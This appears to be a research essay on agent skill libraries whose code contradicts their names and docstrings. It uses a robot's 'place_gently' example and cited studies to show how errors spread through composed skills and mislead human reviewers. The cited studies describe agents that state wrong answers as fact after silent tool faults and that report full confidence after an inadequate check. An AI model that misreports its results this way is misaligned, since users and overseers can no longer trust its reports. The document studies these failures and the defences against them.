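DeepSeek had the best score without a skill and was also the best at recovering. One could argue from this that false descriptions will stop mattering as models improve, because a strong model will read the code, notice that it doesn't do what the text claims, and work around the problem or repair the skill. Fan and colleagues accept a modest version of this argument. They advise people to use stronger models when skills are unchecked, but still recommend checked skills when accuracy or speed matters.

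Their data give the argument some support, although three models can't establish a trend. Without a skill, Qwen scored lower than Haiku, but it followed faults slightly less often. Weak models also fail for reasons unrelated to false text, such as overlooking correct instructions. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) examined runs in which weak models failed despite having a helpful skill, and 86% of those runs broke a requirement stated in the skill.

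A search found no repeat of Fan and colleagues' experiment with a leading 2026 model. Related studies do show stronger models avoiding some of the same problems:

- **Describing their own code.** *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) had models write programs to predict risks, such as the risk to a child if the authorities don't investigate a report. With prompts that gave context, the share of answers with misleading claims about the program fell from 8.1% in an initial set of models to 0.15% in a frontier set. Without guidance on method, it fell from 3.8% to 1.1%.
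- **Rejecting unsuitable tools.** In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of agents with large collections of tools, GPT-5.4 never chose a replacement tool whose meaning was misleading.
- **Repairing skills.** *SkillFlow* (2026) compared how 11 models maintained a skill library over a series of tasks. Most could write a skill, but they differed more in whether they could recognize a bad one and improve it. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to doing this reliably.

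Better models may therefore write fewer false descriptions and repair more of the ones they find. But in the cases *SkillFlow* describes, the skills that were repaired and reused had first failed in some concrete way, and a mismatch doesn't always cause a failure that an agent can see.

### Faults that give no warning

The argument assumes that the model reads the relevant code. In the Agent Skills format, a model can run a script without opening it, and a false description may already have led it to choose the wrong skill. Fan and colleagues' figure of 97.1% doesn't show that agents read the relevant code, because opening any file in the skill counted as reading the skill. An agent could read SKILL.md and run the faulty script without seeing its code.

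If the model hasn't read the code, it has to notice the problem from the result. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested this in 1,920 trials by introducing faults into the tools that six models used. The models treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the correct format. They also reported nonexistent problems 26.8% of the time, so some of the 58.8% may have been right by chance. Asking the models to check the result after every call did not close the gap.

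Let $v$ be the share of faults that produce an error message. If a model misses a share $m_e$ of these and a share $m_s$ of silent faults, it misses an overall share of

$$m = v\,m_e + (1-v)\,m_s.$$

If half of the faults are silent, the model misses about 25% of all faults at the rates from that experiment. If it learned to catch every error message, it would still miss about 21%. Getting much below that requires a model that notices silent faults more often.

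It isn't clear that stronger models are much better at this. In *PlanBench-XL*, GPT-5.4 reused the value from a silently failed tool in 55.9% of its follow-up steps, compared with 42.2% across all the models. No model passed on an error message as if it were a value. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on tasks with deliberately broken tools and found that how the agents failed depended more on the type of fault than on the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, up to 38% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. When a tool returned an outright refusal, the agents tended to report failure.

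The evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning helps. Kaynar and colleagues found that such false answers rose by 8.3 percentage points when they removed the models' step-by-step reasoning. But in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, reasoning versions of models noticed fewer faults than the ordinary versions and recovered no more often.

Recent leading models can also trust a check that doesn't cover what they need to know. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), an agent had to verify records that contained an inconsistency about location. Some models called a verification tool that checked only whether the times agreed, accepted its approval and reported full confidence. Others explained the problem away. None of the models tested on this case, which included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked out the inconsistency for itself. *AgentAbstain* uses the case to illustrate a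 type of failure, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Most of these studies test broken tools, not tools with false descriptions, but an agent may have equally little evidence of the problem in both cases. For example, if `read_inbox` also deleted the messages, even a perfect check of the text it returns would not reveal the deletion.

A strong model could avoid these failures by reading the code before using it. `place_gently` has only six lines, and a current model would very likely answer correctly if asked whether the function senses contact. During a task, though, the model has to think of that question itself while planning how to clear a table, and the docstring already appears to answer it.

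Experience won't prompt the robot to compare the skill's docstring with its code either, as long as it handles only sponges and wooden blocks. Every run succeeds, which makes the skill look more and more reliable. The first clear sign of trouble is a broken wine glass, which the robot could blame on a weak stem or a poor grip. To find the real cause, it has to make the comparison it could have made before it picked up the glass.

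## How an error spreads through skills built on other skills

By the time the wine glass breaks, the robot may have written other skills that call `place_gently`. Reusing a skill saves an agent from writing the same steps again, but it also passes on any errors in it. *SkillOps* (2026), which describes a system for maintaining skill libraries, uses the term "skill technical debt" for defects that may not break any one skill but that harm later attempts to find, combine and run skills.

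A mismatch can spread in two ways. A new skill can inherit wrong behaviour from a skill it calls, because the model that wrote the new skill relied on the old skill's description. A model can also copy the false claim into the new skill's description. The two often happen together, but either can happen alone, and they need different repairs.

### From `place_gently` to `clear_table`

Suppose someone asks the household robot to put a tumbler on the table. The agent finds `place_gently`, reads that it lowers an object until it feels contact, and writes a skill around it. A week later, someone asks it to clear the dining table, and it builds on the new skill:

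```python
def set_glass_on_table(glass, table):
    """Lowers a glass until it touches the table, then lets go."""
    place_gently(glass, free_spot(table))

def clear_table(table, side_table):
    """Moves everything to the side table. Safe for fragile glasses."""
    for item in objects_on(table):
        if is_glass(item):
            set_glass_on_table(item, side_table)
        else:
            place_gently(item, free_spot(side_table))
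```

Both new skills inherit the 2 cm drop. If the description of `place_gently` had mentioned the drop, the agent could have called the force-sensing `move_z_f2` instead. The claim about contact is also repeated in the docstring of `set_glass_on_table` in slightly different words, and in `clear_table` it becomes a general assurance about fragile glasses. That assurance is harder to check than the original claim because it no longer mentions contact.

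Each skill enters the library after one successful run:

| Skill | First task | What the success test checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| `place_gently` | Put a sponge on a shelf | The sponge is on the shelf | Whether the robot sensed contact |
| `set_glass_on_table` | Put a thick tumbler on the table | The tumbler is standing on the table | Whether it was touching the table when the gripper opened |
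| `clear_table` | Clear two plates and a tumbler | The dining table is empty and the side table holds all three | Whether a fragile glass would survive |

All three pass, since a thick tumbler can survive a 2 cm drop. Some more careful checks would also miss the problem. Programmers often test a function by replacing the functions it calls with stand-ins that behave as documented, and `set_glass_on_table` would pass with a stand-in for `place_gently` that stops at contact. Someone who compared the docstring of `clear_table` with its code would find a separate branch for glasses, which looks like extra care. To find the problem, a test would have to measure the glass's speed or the force on it as it lands, or use a glass thin enough to break.

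Voyager's rule that descriptions must not mention helper functions could encourage the model to copy the wording of a helper's name into the description of the function that calls it. If a new function calls `place_gently`, for example, the natural summary is that the new function places the object gently.

The best repair depends on how the error spread. Adding contact sensing to `place_gently` would fix the behaviour of all three skills, but correcting only its docstring would leave the other two descriptions false. The library doesn't record that their wording came from `place_gently`, so someone would have to search for every skill that calls it and reread each description. Even that would miss a skill whose description repeats the claim but whose code doesn't call the function.

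### Nested skills in SkillCraft

The best measurements of inherited errors come from *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 126 tasks with repeated parts, such as compiling information on several dog breeds, and let them save sequences of tool calls as code. In the flat version, a saved skill could call only the basic tools. In the nested version, it could also call other skills, up to ten levels deep.

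| | GPT-5.2 success | GPT-5.2 tokens per task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 success | Claude Sonnet 4.5 tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 87% | 1.23 million | 94% | 1.36 million |
| Flat skills | 90% | 0.26 million | 96% | 0.40 million |
| Nested skills | 79% | 0.60 million | 96% | 0.63 million |

GPT-5.2 solved about 14 fewer tasks with nested skills than with flat skills, and did worse than with no skills at all. Claude solved the same number of tasks either way but used more tokens with nested skills.

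In one failure, a low-level skill, `get_breed_profile`, left some fields empty for rare breeds. A second skill called it and tried to split the breed's temperament description into words, which caused an error when the description was empty. The top-level skill, which was supposed to compile an encyclopedia of breeds, then failed too. The system checked the output of new skills, for example by rejecting a skill if more than half of its output fields were unknown, empty or zero, but a profile with one or two gaps could pass that check.

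Chen and colleagues identify three causes of such failures. A skill depends on everything beneath it, early skills can have faults that appear only on reuse, and tracing a nested failure often takes more effort than redoing the work with basic tools. In the nested version, the share of skill runs that finished without an error was often 95% to 99%, but this did not lead to more successful tasks. A skill can finish without an error and still return something its caller can't use.

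The experiment doesn't show how many of these faults involved false descriptions, because Chen and colleagues did not compare each skill's text with its code. The dog-breed failure was also easy to notice because the program stopped, whereas `clear_table` goes on to the next item after dropping a tumbler.

### How LILO documents its functions

The clearest documented case of copied claims comes from *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system that builds a library as it solves sets of small programming tasks. The tasks involve editing words (REGEX), answering questions about scenes of coloured objects (CLEVR) and drawing shapes by steering a pen (LOGO).

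Each round has three stages. Codex and a systematic search program first try to solve the tasks. A compression program called Stitch then looks for fragments that recur in the solutions and turns them into functions. It chooses the function $f$ that minimizes

$$|f| + \sum_{\pi}|\text{rewrite}(\pi, f)|,$$

where $|f|$ is the function's length and the sum is the total length of all the solutions $\pi$ once they use it. A fragment is worth storing if it shortens the solutions by more than its own length. Stitch produces up to ten functions per round and gives them only numbers, such as `fn_42`.

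In the last stage, called AutoDoc, GPT-3.5 names and describes the functions one after another. For each function, the prompt contains its code, up to ten examples of its use in solved tasks, and the library so far, including the names and descriptions the model has already written. These help when they are right. In one run, the model named a function `vowel_regex`, then named a later function that used "not `vowel_regex`" `replace_consonant_with_substring`. But the prompt also contains any false statements the model has already made.

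To measure the value of documentation, Grand and colleagues switched off the systematic search and compared libraries with and without AutoDoc. The table gives the share of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

| Domain | Codex without a library | Numbered functions | Named and described functions | Gain from documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
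| REGEX | 76.1% (12.0) | 53.2% (5.4) | 62.9% (1.5) | 9.73 points |
| CLEVR | 88.7% (1.5) | 85.8% (9.7) | 88.0% (8.3) | 2.27 points |
| LOGO | 32.1% (8.1) | 21.0% (20.9) | 21.0% (9.5) | 0.00 points |

Codex did worse with a library of numbered functions than with no library. Documentation recovered part of the loss on REGEX and most of it on CLEVR, but each condition was run only three times, and the CLEVR gain is well within the variation between runs. The lack of a gain on LOGO is also uncertain, because results there varied even more.

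### The errors that AutoDoc repeated

Grand and colleagues attribute the missing gain on LOGO to false descriptions. They report that AutoDoc sometimes described one function with a statement that was true of another. Their example is the statement that the angle of each side increases with every repetition. They consider it correct for `fn_27`, which draws polygons, and ambiguous for `fn_31`, which draws snowflakes. They consider the corresponding statement for `fn_34` wrong. It describes a line that doubles in length at each step, but the code draws a polygon with sides of equal length.

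The printed library fits this account only loosely. The statement about angles appears in the description of `fn_29`, not `fn_27`, and is doubtful even there because the code turns the pen by the same amount each time. The error in `fn_34` is about length, not angle, and could come from misreading an instruction that multiplies the line's length by two.

Other entries in the printed libraries are stronger evidence of copying, although the paper doesn't discuss them as errors:

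| Function | What the code does | What the description claims |
|---|---|---|
| `fn_33` (LOGO) | Draws a snowflake with small polygons as arms | The arms are lines of a specified length, in the same words as for `fn_31`, whose arms are larger polygons |
| `fn_60` (CLEVR) | Picks out metal objects | It picks out objects of "the specified material" |
| Six functions (REGEX) | Work on a word's individual letters | They work on pieces of text "separated by periods" |

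The CLEVR case is the simplest. An earlier function, `fn_56`, takes a material as an input, and its description correctly says so. The model gave `fn_60` exactly the same description, which is wrong because `fn_60` calls `fn_56` with the material fixed as metal. In REGEX, a full stop in the code stands for any letter, but the model seems to have mistaken it for punctuation once and then repeated the mistake.

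The model might have produced the identical text by making the same mistake twice independently rather than by copying, because `fn_31` and `fn_33` have almost the same code and AutoDoc's settings left little randomness in the output. Describing each function in a separate prompt, without the earlier descriptions, would help show which happened, but Grand and colleagues did not report such a test.

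They also did not test whether the false descriptions caused the missing gain on LOGO. They attribute it to the descriptions in one passage, but write in another only that such errors may affect performance. The printed libraries come from the full system's best run in each domain. Those runs solved 93.2% of the REGEX test tasks and 73.9% of the LOGO tasks, the highest LOGO result of any version in the main comparison. A library can evidently contain several false descriptions and still be very useful. The systematic search does not depend on descriptions, and Codex also saw solved examples, which showed how to use a function even when its description was wrong.

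GPT-3.5 is also an old model. Grand and colleagues tried GPT-4 on REGEX and got similar task results much more slowly, but they did not count false descriptions for either model. Newer models would probably avoid some of these mistakes, but a false description could still influence later ones, because giving the model its earlier descriptions remains a sensible way to keep a library consistent.

### Names that survive rewriting

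An agent that merges or repairs skills may rewrite the code completely, and could then correct a false name. The case study *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* suggests that a model can keep a false name even when it understands the code. Claude Opus 4.6 kept false names while restoring scrambled code, and in 15 of 17 answers with a wrong name, it also described the operation correctly in a comment or in the surrounding text. Telling it to check each name against the calculation made no difference in any of 12 runs. Asking it instead to write a fresh program removed the wrong names in most cases.

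The study covers two programs and mainly one model, and its single author knew which names were wrong when judging the comments. Wrong names did not survive when the code was readable, as it usually is in a skill library, so the result is more relevant to how an agent approaches a rewrite. An agent that tries to preserve the old names, perhaps because other skills call them, may keep a name that its own comment contradicts.

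### The chance of calling a mismatched skill

If each skill has a mismatch with probability $p$, the chance that one called skill has none is $1-p$. If the mismatches are independent, the chance that $d$ called skills all have none is $(1-p)^d$. A skill that calls $d$ others therefore calls at least one with a mismatch with probability

$$1-(1-p)^d.$$

Shi and colleagues found a rate of 11.2% among MCP tools, which gives a rough value for $p$, although it may not apply to model-written skills. With $p = 0.11$, the result is $1 - 0.89^5$, or 44%, for $d = 5$ and 69% for $d = 10$. If $d$ includes skills called indirectly, it can grow quickly as the library gains levels. `clear_table` depends on `place_gently` twice, but $d$ should count it only once because both calls would share the same mismatch.

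Mismatches are unlikely to be independent. Shi and colleagues found them concentrated in certain servers, and a model that copies its own descriptions would also produce clusters. Suppose that 47% of skills are mismatched in a fifth of libraries, and 2% in the rest. The average is still 11%, but a skill that calls five others in its library has about a 27% chance of calling at least one mismatched skill, compared with 44% if mismatches were independent. Skills that call one mismatched skill are also likely to call several.

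In the *SKILL++* audit, 18 of 85 chosen skills had descriptions that misstated their code. At that rate, a skill that calls five others would have about a 70% chance of calling at least one with a mismatch. But agents don't choose skills at random. An exaggerated description can attract more callers, which would raise the chance, and an agent may already have repaired the skills it uses most, which would lower it.

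To spread an error, a mismatch must also affect something the caller relies on. `clear_table` could safely call a skill that misdescribes its log file's format if `clear_table` never reads the log. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) applies this idea to changes in a skill's environment. Its system, SkillGuard, lists the assumptions a skill depends on and checks only those. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases without a harmful change, while checks without such lists had a false-alarm rate of 40%. Fan and colleagues likewise conclude that counting a skill's faults is not enough to judge its risk.

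Let $r$ be the share of mismatches that matter to the caller, and $m$ the share of those that the agent fails to catch or work around. If these shares apply independently to each called skill, the chance of harm is

$$1-(1-p\,r\,m)^d.$$

If both shares are one half, the 44% falls to 13%. These shares are invented, and no study has measured them for composed skills. The recovery rates in Fan and colleagues' experiment are probably too high for composed skills, because the agents in that experiment could look at a result and change their approach. A composed skill usually runs several steps before the model sees any output, so the agent can't intervene between steps unless the code allows it.

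### When reuse reveals a fault

Building on old skills can also reveal their mistakes, because a new caller may use a skill in situations that its first test did not cover. An agent that notices a failure can repair the skill for every later caller.

*SimSkill* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a case in which this worked. An agent teaches itself to use SUMO, a road traffic simulator. It proposes a task, attempts it, has a separate critic check the result, and stores useful lessons as skills. It went from 5 skills to 150 in about 80 hours.

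In one task, the agent had to reconstruct traffic from vehicles' GPS traces. It combined several existing skills, including `load-osm-network`, which imports road maps. That skill's script failed for areas with negative longitudes (anywhere west of Greenwich) because it mishandled its command-line arguments. The agent fixed the script, corrected the skill's written instructions and stored both repairs along with the new skill. Later skills could then use the repaired script with instructions that matched it.

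This is a single example, and Liu and colleagues did not report how many of the 60 skill revisions they recorded began with a failure in a new combination. The map script also failed visibly, which gave the agent a reason to investigate. Liu and colleagues warn that script errors can pass unnoticed into later combinations, so they run regular maintenance in which the agent compares recently changed skills with the rest of the library and repairs inconsistencies.

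How often reuse spreads or reveals errors depends partly on how often agents use skills outside the task that produced them. Hu, Liang and Zhu (2026), in *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, measured this for an agent that operates desktop software. The agent attempted the same 26 tasks in the image editor GIMP 35 times and revised its skills after each round. 43.3% of its skill calls retrieved a skill from a different task.

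The figure comes from a single run that ended with 27 skills, and it counts skills the agent opened, whether or not it followed them. These skills did not call each other as code, so the figure measures reuse in general rather than composition. Repeating the same tasks also gave the agent many chances to use skills from the task at hand. The share from other tasks would probably have been higher if no task had recurred.

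In the same run, noticing a failure didn't always lead to a repair. The agent repeatedly edited a skill for adding transparency to an image, but the task the skill came from succeeded in only 2 of 35 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that the fault may have been in how the agent chose or located its clicks, which editing the skill's text might not fix.

The longer the robot goes without breaking a glass, the more skills it may build on `place_gently`. If it handles a wine glass the day after storing the skill, it has only one function to repair. After a year of handling only tumblers, it may have dozens of skills that drop things, possibly including some described as handling objects safely.

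### Failures when every description is true

Accurate descriptions would not prevent every failure of this kind. Suppose the robot has a skill called `rest_arm`, correctly described as switching off the arm's sensors to save power. A composed skill calls it and then calls `move_z_f2`, which lowers an object until the force sensor reads 2 N. With the sensor off, the reading never changes, and the arm pushes the glass into the table. Both descriptions are true under normal conditions, but `move_z_f2` needs the force sensor that `rest_arm` has switched off.

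Skills can also interfere without calling each other. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) tested coding agents with one skill installed and then with a similar second skill added. The agents completed about as many tasks as before, but the share of the first skill's core functions that they carried out fell by 2.6 percentage points. In 12.1% of runs with both installed, they used only the second skill. A test of task success would miss this interference, which can occur even when neither skill's description is false.

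*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports a more extreme result, but its skills are blocks of learned numbers added to a model's input, not programs. Each block enabled the model to perform one operation, such as shifting the digits of a number. When the model had to apply two operations in a single call, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When it applied them in separate calls, with the second using the written result of the first, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. Code skills combine differently, so this is only an analogy, but it is another reason to test a combination as well as its parts.

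## What human reviewers learn from names and descriptions

The robot's success tests don't detect the 2 cm drop in `place_gently`, and the models that build on the skill may miss it too. A human reviewer could still catch it, since the fault is visible in six lines of Python. But a reviewer who reads only the name and docstring will think the skill senses contact.

### The argument that code makes an agent auditable

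An agent that stores its skills as code seems easier to check than one that learns by adjusting the billions of numbers in a neural network, which people can't read directly. The argument runs as follows:

1. When an agent runs a skill, the code determines what happens.
2. People can read the code.
3. Reviewers do read the parts that matter before the agent relies on them.
4. Reviewers therefore know what the agent will do when it runs its skills.

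The premise that code determines behaviour is nearly right, although the result also depends on things outside the code, such as the strength of the robot's gripper. Trained people can also read short programs, but it is doubtful that reviewers read the parts that matter.

Suppose a reviewer is reading `clear_table` and reaches a call to `place_gently`. They will probably assume from the name that the robot sets the object down with care, and go on to the next line. The computer runs the function's body instead. Renaming the function `fn_42` would change how the reviewer reads the call, but not what the computer does. If the body opens the gripper before a glass touches the table, the glass will fall. The reviewer can reason correctly from what they took the name to mean and still be wrong about what the robot will do.

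Even a good reviewer who opens only the functions where a mistake would be serious has to judge from names and descriptions which ones those are. For a robot that clears tables, they are the functions that handle glass. A call to `release_above` would make most people wonder how far above. But according to its docstring, `set_glass_on_table` lowers the glass until it touches the table, so the reviewer seems to have no reason to check the code. A false assurance makes a reviewer less likely to open the function that most needs checking.

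People can still read the code, which is very useful. After a glass breaks, an engineer can open `place_gently` and find the cause in minutes. The argument therefore shows that someone could audit the agent. Whether a reviewer who approved the library has actually done so depends on how people read code with misleading names.

### Naming the functions in a machine-learned library

Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers*, ran an experiment close to this situation. They used DreamCoder, which searches for a program that reproduces given examples of inputs and outputs. Like LILO, it builds a library of functions useful across many tasks, and it gives them placeholder names such as `g1`.

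DreamCoder's code works on the examples but is very odd. One function finds the largest number in a list by keeping every element that has nothing larger than it and returning the first. GPT-3.5 proposed calling this function `getFirstItemMinThanArgumentValue`. When the researchers replaced the body with Python's built-in `max`, the model proposed `calculateMax`, so the style of the code seems to have caused the poor name.

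Their naming system, NomNom, works in four steps:

1. It runs the program on the user's examples and records what goes into each function and what comes out. One record for the function above is that the list 9, 2, 7, 1 gives 9.
2. A language model reads the code and these records and proposes a name.
3. A second model sees only the name and the types of the input and output, and writes a new function to fit them.
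4. The system puts the new function into the program in place of the old one. If the program still gives the right answers on the user's examples, the system accepts the name. If not, it tries again, up to 20 times.

The system names the lowest functions first, so that the model can use their names when it reaches the functions that call them.

Like the robot's success test, this check covers only the situations in the examples. Given the name `findLargestElement`, the second model wrote a loop that starts from a maximum of 0, which gives the wrong answer for a list of negative numbers. The loop passed because the examples contained no negative numbers. The name was right in this case, but a wrong name could pass in the same way.

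Nazari and colleagues tested the system on 144 programs containing 344 functions. They wrote a reference name for each function and counted a proposed name as correct if its spelling was close enough to the reference. This test was strict enough that `countElementsMatchingValue` failed because the reference was `countOccurrencesOfK`. The table's last column is the difference between the share of functions that got any name and the share that got a correct one.

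| What the naming system used | Functions given a name | Accuracy of those names | Functions with a correct name | Functions with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 82% | 24% | 20% | 62% |
| Code and recorded examples | 97% | 60% | 58% | 39% |
| The same, with the rewriting check | 42% | 82% | 34% | 8% |
| Full system, with retries | 76% | 79% | 59% | 17% |

Accuracy rose from 24% to 79%, but most of the new correct names came from showing the model the recorded examples. The rewriting check mainly removed wrong names. In one run, it rejected 121 of 146 wrong names, but also 82 of 198 correct ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong name harms a reader more than a placeholder does.

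### How students read the named functions

Nazari and colleagues then recruited 36 engineering students who knew Python, from seven American and Canadian universities, and put 18 in each of two studies. In the first, the students read four list-processing programs, two with names from the code-only method and two with names from the full system. They explained what each function did and then walked through the program on a particular input. They scored 18% on the researchers' comprehension measure with the code-only names and 76% with the full system's names.

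The researchers judged eight of the 12 code-only names misleading and the other four nonsensical. For example, a function that checks whether a list contains the number 5 had the name `isOddIntList`, and one that returns the *n*th smallest element had the name `getHighestValueInList`. On most questions, every student who saw the code-only names answered incorrectly.

The researchers thought that all the students examined the programs critically, but the students reacted differently to misleading names. Some skipped the question. Others sensed that the name and code did not match but trusted the name anyway. A third group dismissed the name and tried to work out the function from its code. Except in one program, none of them discovered what the functions were for.

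In a real review, a reviewer who can't work out what a skill does can refuse to approve it, which is safe. It is more worrying when a reviewer notices a conflict and trusts the name, because they may approve the skill.

The exception was a program that returns the second and third elements of a list. The code-only method named one of its functions `transformList`, which is vague but not exactly false. This may be why some students could still understand the program, though it was also the shortest of the four.

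Misunderstandings also spread from one function to another. A student who couldn't explain how a function used its helper often couldn't explain the function above it either. When students couldn't follow the code, some guessed from the names how the functions were related. Someone reviewing `clear_table`, several levels above the 2 cm drop, could also guess from the names.

In the second study, the other 18 students rated names for the same programs. On a scale from 0 (inappropriate) to 1 (appropriate), the code-only names averaged 0.11 and the full system's names 0.89. These students could see the recorded inputs and outputs, and most of them checked whether each name fitted the records. This was easier for them than explaining the code was for the students in the first study.

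Execution logs could help people who review skills. Suppose a robot's skill library displayed a log beside the docstring of `place_gently`, showing that the gripper opened 2 cm above the shelf with no reading from any contact sensor. A reviewer could see the conflict without opening the function. However, the log couldn't show what happens in a branch that has never run.

The gap of 58 percentage points in comprehension scores combines the help from good names with the harm from bad ones, because no student saw the programs with plain placeholders. The researchers judged every full-system name in the study appropriate, but about a fifth of the names that system offers are wrong, so the 76% score is close to a best case. The sample was small, the readers were students and the programs were short. A GPT-3.5-generation model proposed the names, and current models would probably do better.

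The main difficulty in applying the result to skills is that the students read code in DreamCoder's style, while model-written skills are usually ordinary Python. Someone who opens `place_gently` can see that nothing in it reads a sensor. The study therefore probably overstates how confused a reviewer would be after opening a misnamed skill. It doesn't measure how often reviewers would open one, because the students were given the code and told to explain it.

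### Professional programmers and misleading names

Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, compared real names with meaningless ones. They asked nine professional developers to explain six short functions from widely used Java libraries. They hid each function's name and changed only its variable names. For each function, one group saw the original variable names from the start. The other group first saw single letters such as `a` and `b`, gave an explanation, and then saw the real names in two stages.

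On three functions, the original names saved a lot of time. Developers who had them took 2.5 to 8 minutes to understand a function that reverses part of an array, compared with 7 to 19 minutes for those who began with letters. On two other functions, the original names did harm:

- **`replaceChars`** swaps individual characters for other characters. Two of the four developers who began with the original names thought that it replaced one piece of text with another, and kept that answer. Everyone who began with letters got it right.
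- **`abbreviateMiddle`** shortens a text by cutting out its middle. One of its variables has a name that suggests "target string" but holds a number. With the original names, one developer gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer. Everyone who began with letters got it right.

The developers who began with letters could see the real names later, and on `replaceChars` the first set was enough for them to understand the function. Their advantage may therefore have come from studying the code before they could guess an answer from the names. If so, reviewers should read a skill's body before its name and docstring. The evidence for this is weak because each group had so few people.

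Avidan and Feitelson did not choose these functions for their bad names, and realized how bad some of the names were only during the experiment. The original programmers presumably thought the names were fine. That makes the experiment more relevant to unintentional mismatches than tests in which researchers made names false on purpose. But it tested only variable names, so it doesn't show how strongly a false function name or docstring would mislead the same people.

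Three of the four developers who began with the original names of `replaceChars` said early on that the variable names made its purpose clear and that they only had to confirm it. All three were wrong, and only one changed his answer after reading further. Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol (2015), in *Linguistic antipatterns*, discuss this kind of error as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first interpretation. They also draw on an older theory by Brooks, in which a programmer guesses what a program does, looks for evidence to support the guess, and, if a comment and the code conflict, trusts whichever fits it better. A reviewer who expects `place_gently` to be gentle could take its two-stage descent, first to 20 cm and then to 2 cm, as evidence of care.

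Arnaoudova and colleagues also asked developers about 17 kinds of conflict between names, comments and code, such as a function called `isValid` that returns nothing. Among 30 developers who had not worked on the code, 69% considered such conflicts poor practice. Among 14 who had, the figure was 51%, and they removed only 5 of the 47 examples the researchers pointed out. People who know a program can live with a bad name because they remember what the code does, but someone reviewing a library that a model wrote has no such memory. These figures measure opinions, not how well anyone understood the code.

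Misleading text can make code harder to work with even when it doesn't fool the reader. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical and Structural Inconsistencies on Developers’ Cognitive Load*, Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues had 25 students look for bugs while wearing a headband that measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain, a sign of mental effort. Inconsistent names and comments increased effort throughout the code, not just at the bad names, and students took longer and succeeded less often. The students' own ratings of difficulty did not match the measured effort, so reviewers may also misjudge how hard a skill was to check.

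Misleading names may not fool every reviewer. In the student data that Le and colleagues used, the most experienced students did no worse with misleading names. However, they were working out the result for one particular input, which forces a reader to follow each step. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) points out that professionals also use documentation, browsers and other tools when they read code. Experiments with isolated functions leave these out, so a reviewer at work might catch more mismatches between names and code.

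### Wrong comments and later bugs

If false text misleads programmers in practice, the history of their software should contain evidence of it. Radmanesh and colleagues looked for this evidence in eight Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation. They sampled changes that had introduced bugs, which they found by tracing back from later fixes, and a similar number that had not. They compared each sampled change with every earlier version from the previous seven days. For each function that differed, they used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the comment in the newer version matched the code.

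The result is an odds ratio. Among the records with an inconsistent comment, 5,067 led to a bug-introducing change and 3,313 did not, so the odds were 1.53 to 1. Among the consistent records, the counts were 34,183 and 33,962, or about 1.01 to 1. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{5067/3313}{34183/33962} \approx 1.52.$$

In Radmanesh and colleagues' sample, 60% of the inconsistent records led to a bug-introducing change, compared with 50% of the consistent ones. Their figure of 1.5 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

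The ratio shrinks over a longer period:

| Versions compared with the sampled change | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| From the previous 7 days | 1.52 |
| From the previous 14 days | 1.14 |
| From the earlier of those two weeks only | 0.95 |

Radmanesh and colleagues conclude that an inconsistency does the most damage soon after it appears. But their inconsistent group includes comments that were already wrong before the period began, so the periods don't cleanly measure how old an inconsistency was. A misleading comment should also keep misleading people as long as it stays in the code, which makes the ratio of 0.95 hard to explain.

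The projects also differed widely. By the paper's counts, the one-week ratio was above 1 in six of the eight projects, with a high of 2.68, and below 1 in the other two. For one of those two, the paper reports the ratio as 2.44, but its counts give 0.24.

Even a steady ratio wouldn't show that wrong comments cause bugs, since haste or complicated code could produce both. One large change can also contribute hundreds of records, so a few bad weeks could greatly affect the totals. The ratios don't adjust for any of these factors. The study also doesn't show that the programmers who introduced the bugs had read the comments. Mozilla developers wrote faulty code because they believed the comments on `PR_Write`. That case is better evidence that wrong comments can cause bugs, but it doesn't show how often they do.

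### A reading budget for `clear_table`

People may rely on names because they don't have time to read everything. Suppose `clear_table` has grown to 40 lines because it now stacks plates and sorts cutlery. It depends, directly or indirectly, on twelve other skills that total 440 lines. A reviewer who trusts the names of those skills has to read only 40 lines instead of 480.

At a hypothetical rate of 200 lines an hour, the short review takes 12 minutes and the full one takes 2 hours and 24 minutes. In six hours, the reviewer could review 30 skills of this kind by trusting names, or two and a half by reading everything. When an agent adds several skills a day, few employers would pay for a full review of each one.

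The short review shows only that the 40 lines do what they seem to do if all twelve descriptions are true. If each description has an independent 11% chance of being wrong, as in the earlier calculation, the chance that at least one of the twelve is wrong is $1 - 0.89^{12}$, or 75%. The chance of harm is lower, but the reviewer can't tell from the 40 lines whether a wrong description matters to `clear_table`.

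### Checking each skill once

The obvious reply is that nobody needs to read the same twelve skills again for every new skill built on them. A reviewer can check each one once and trust its description afterwards, much as programmers use a standard software library without reading its source. If $n$ composed skills of 40 lines all depend on the same twelve skills, the totals are:

| Way of reviewing | Lines to read | For ten composed skills | Time at 200 lines an hour |
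|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every name | $40n$ | 400 | 2 hours |
| Read everything each time | $480n$ | 4,800 | 24 hours |
| Check the twelve once, then trust them | $440 + 40n$ | 840 | 4.2 hours |

This is a good reply. As more skills share the same foundations, the number of lines to review per skill gets closer to 40, and the reviewer has a reason to trust the names. Sharing foundations also makes skills that call one another easier to review than separate programs that each repeat the same steps.

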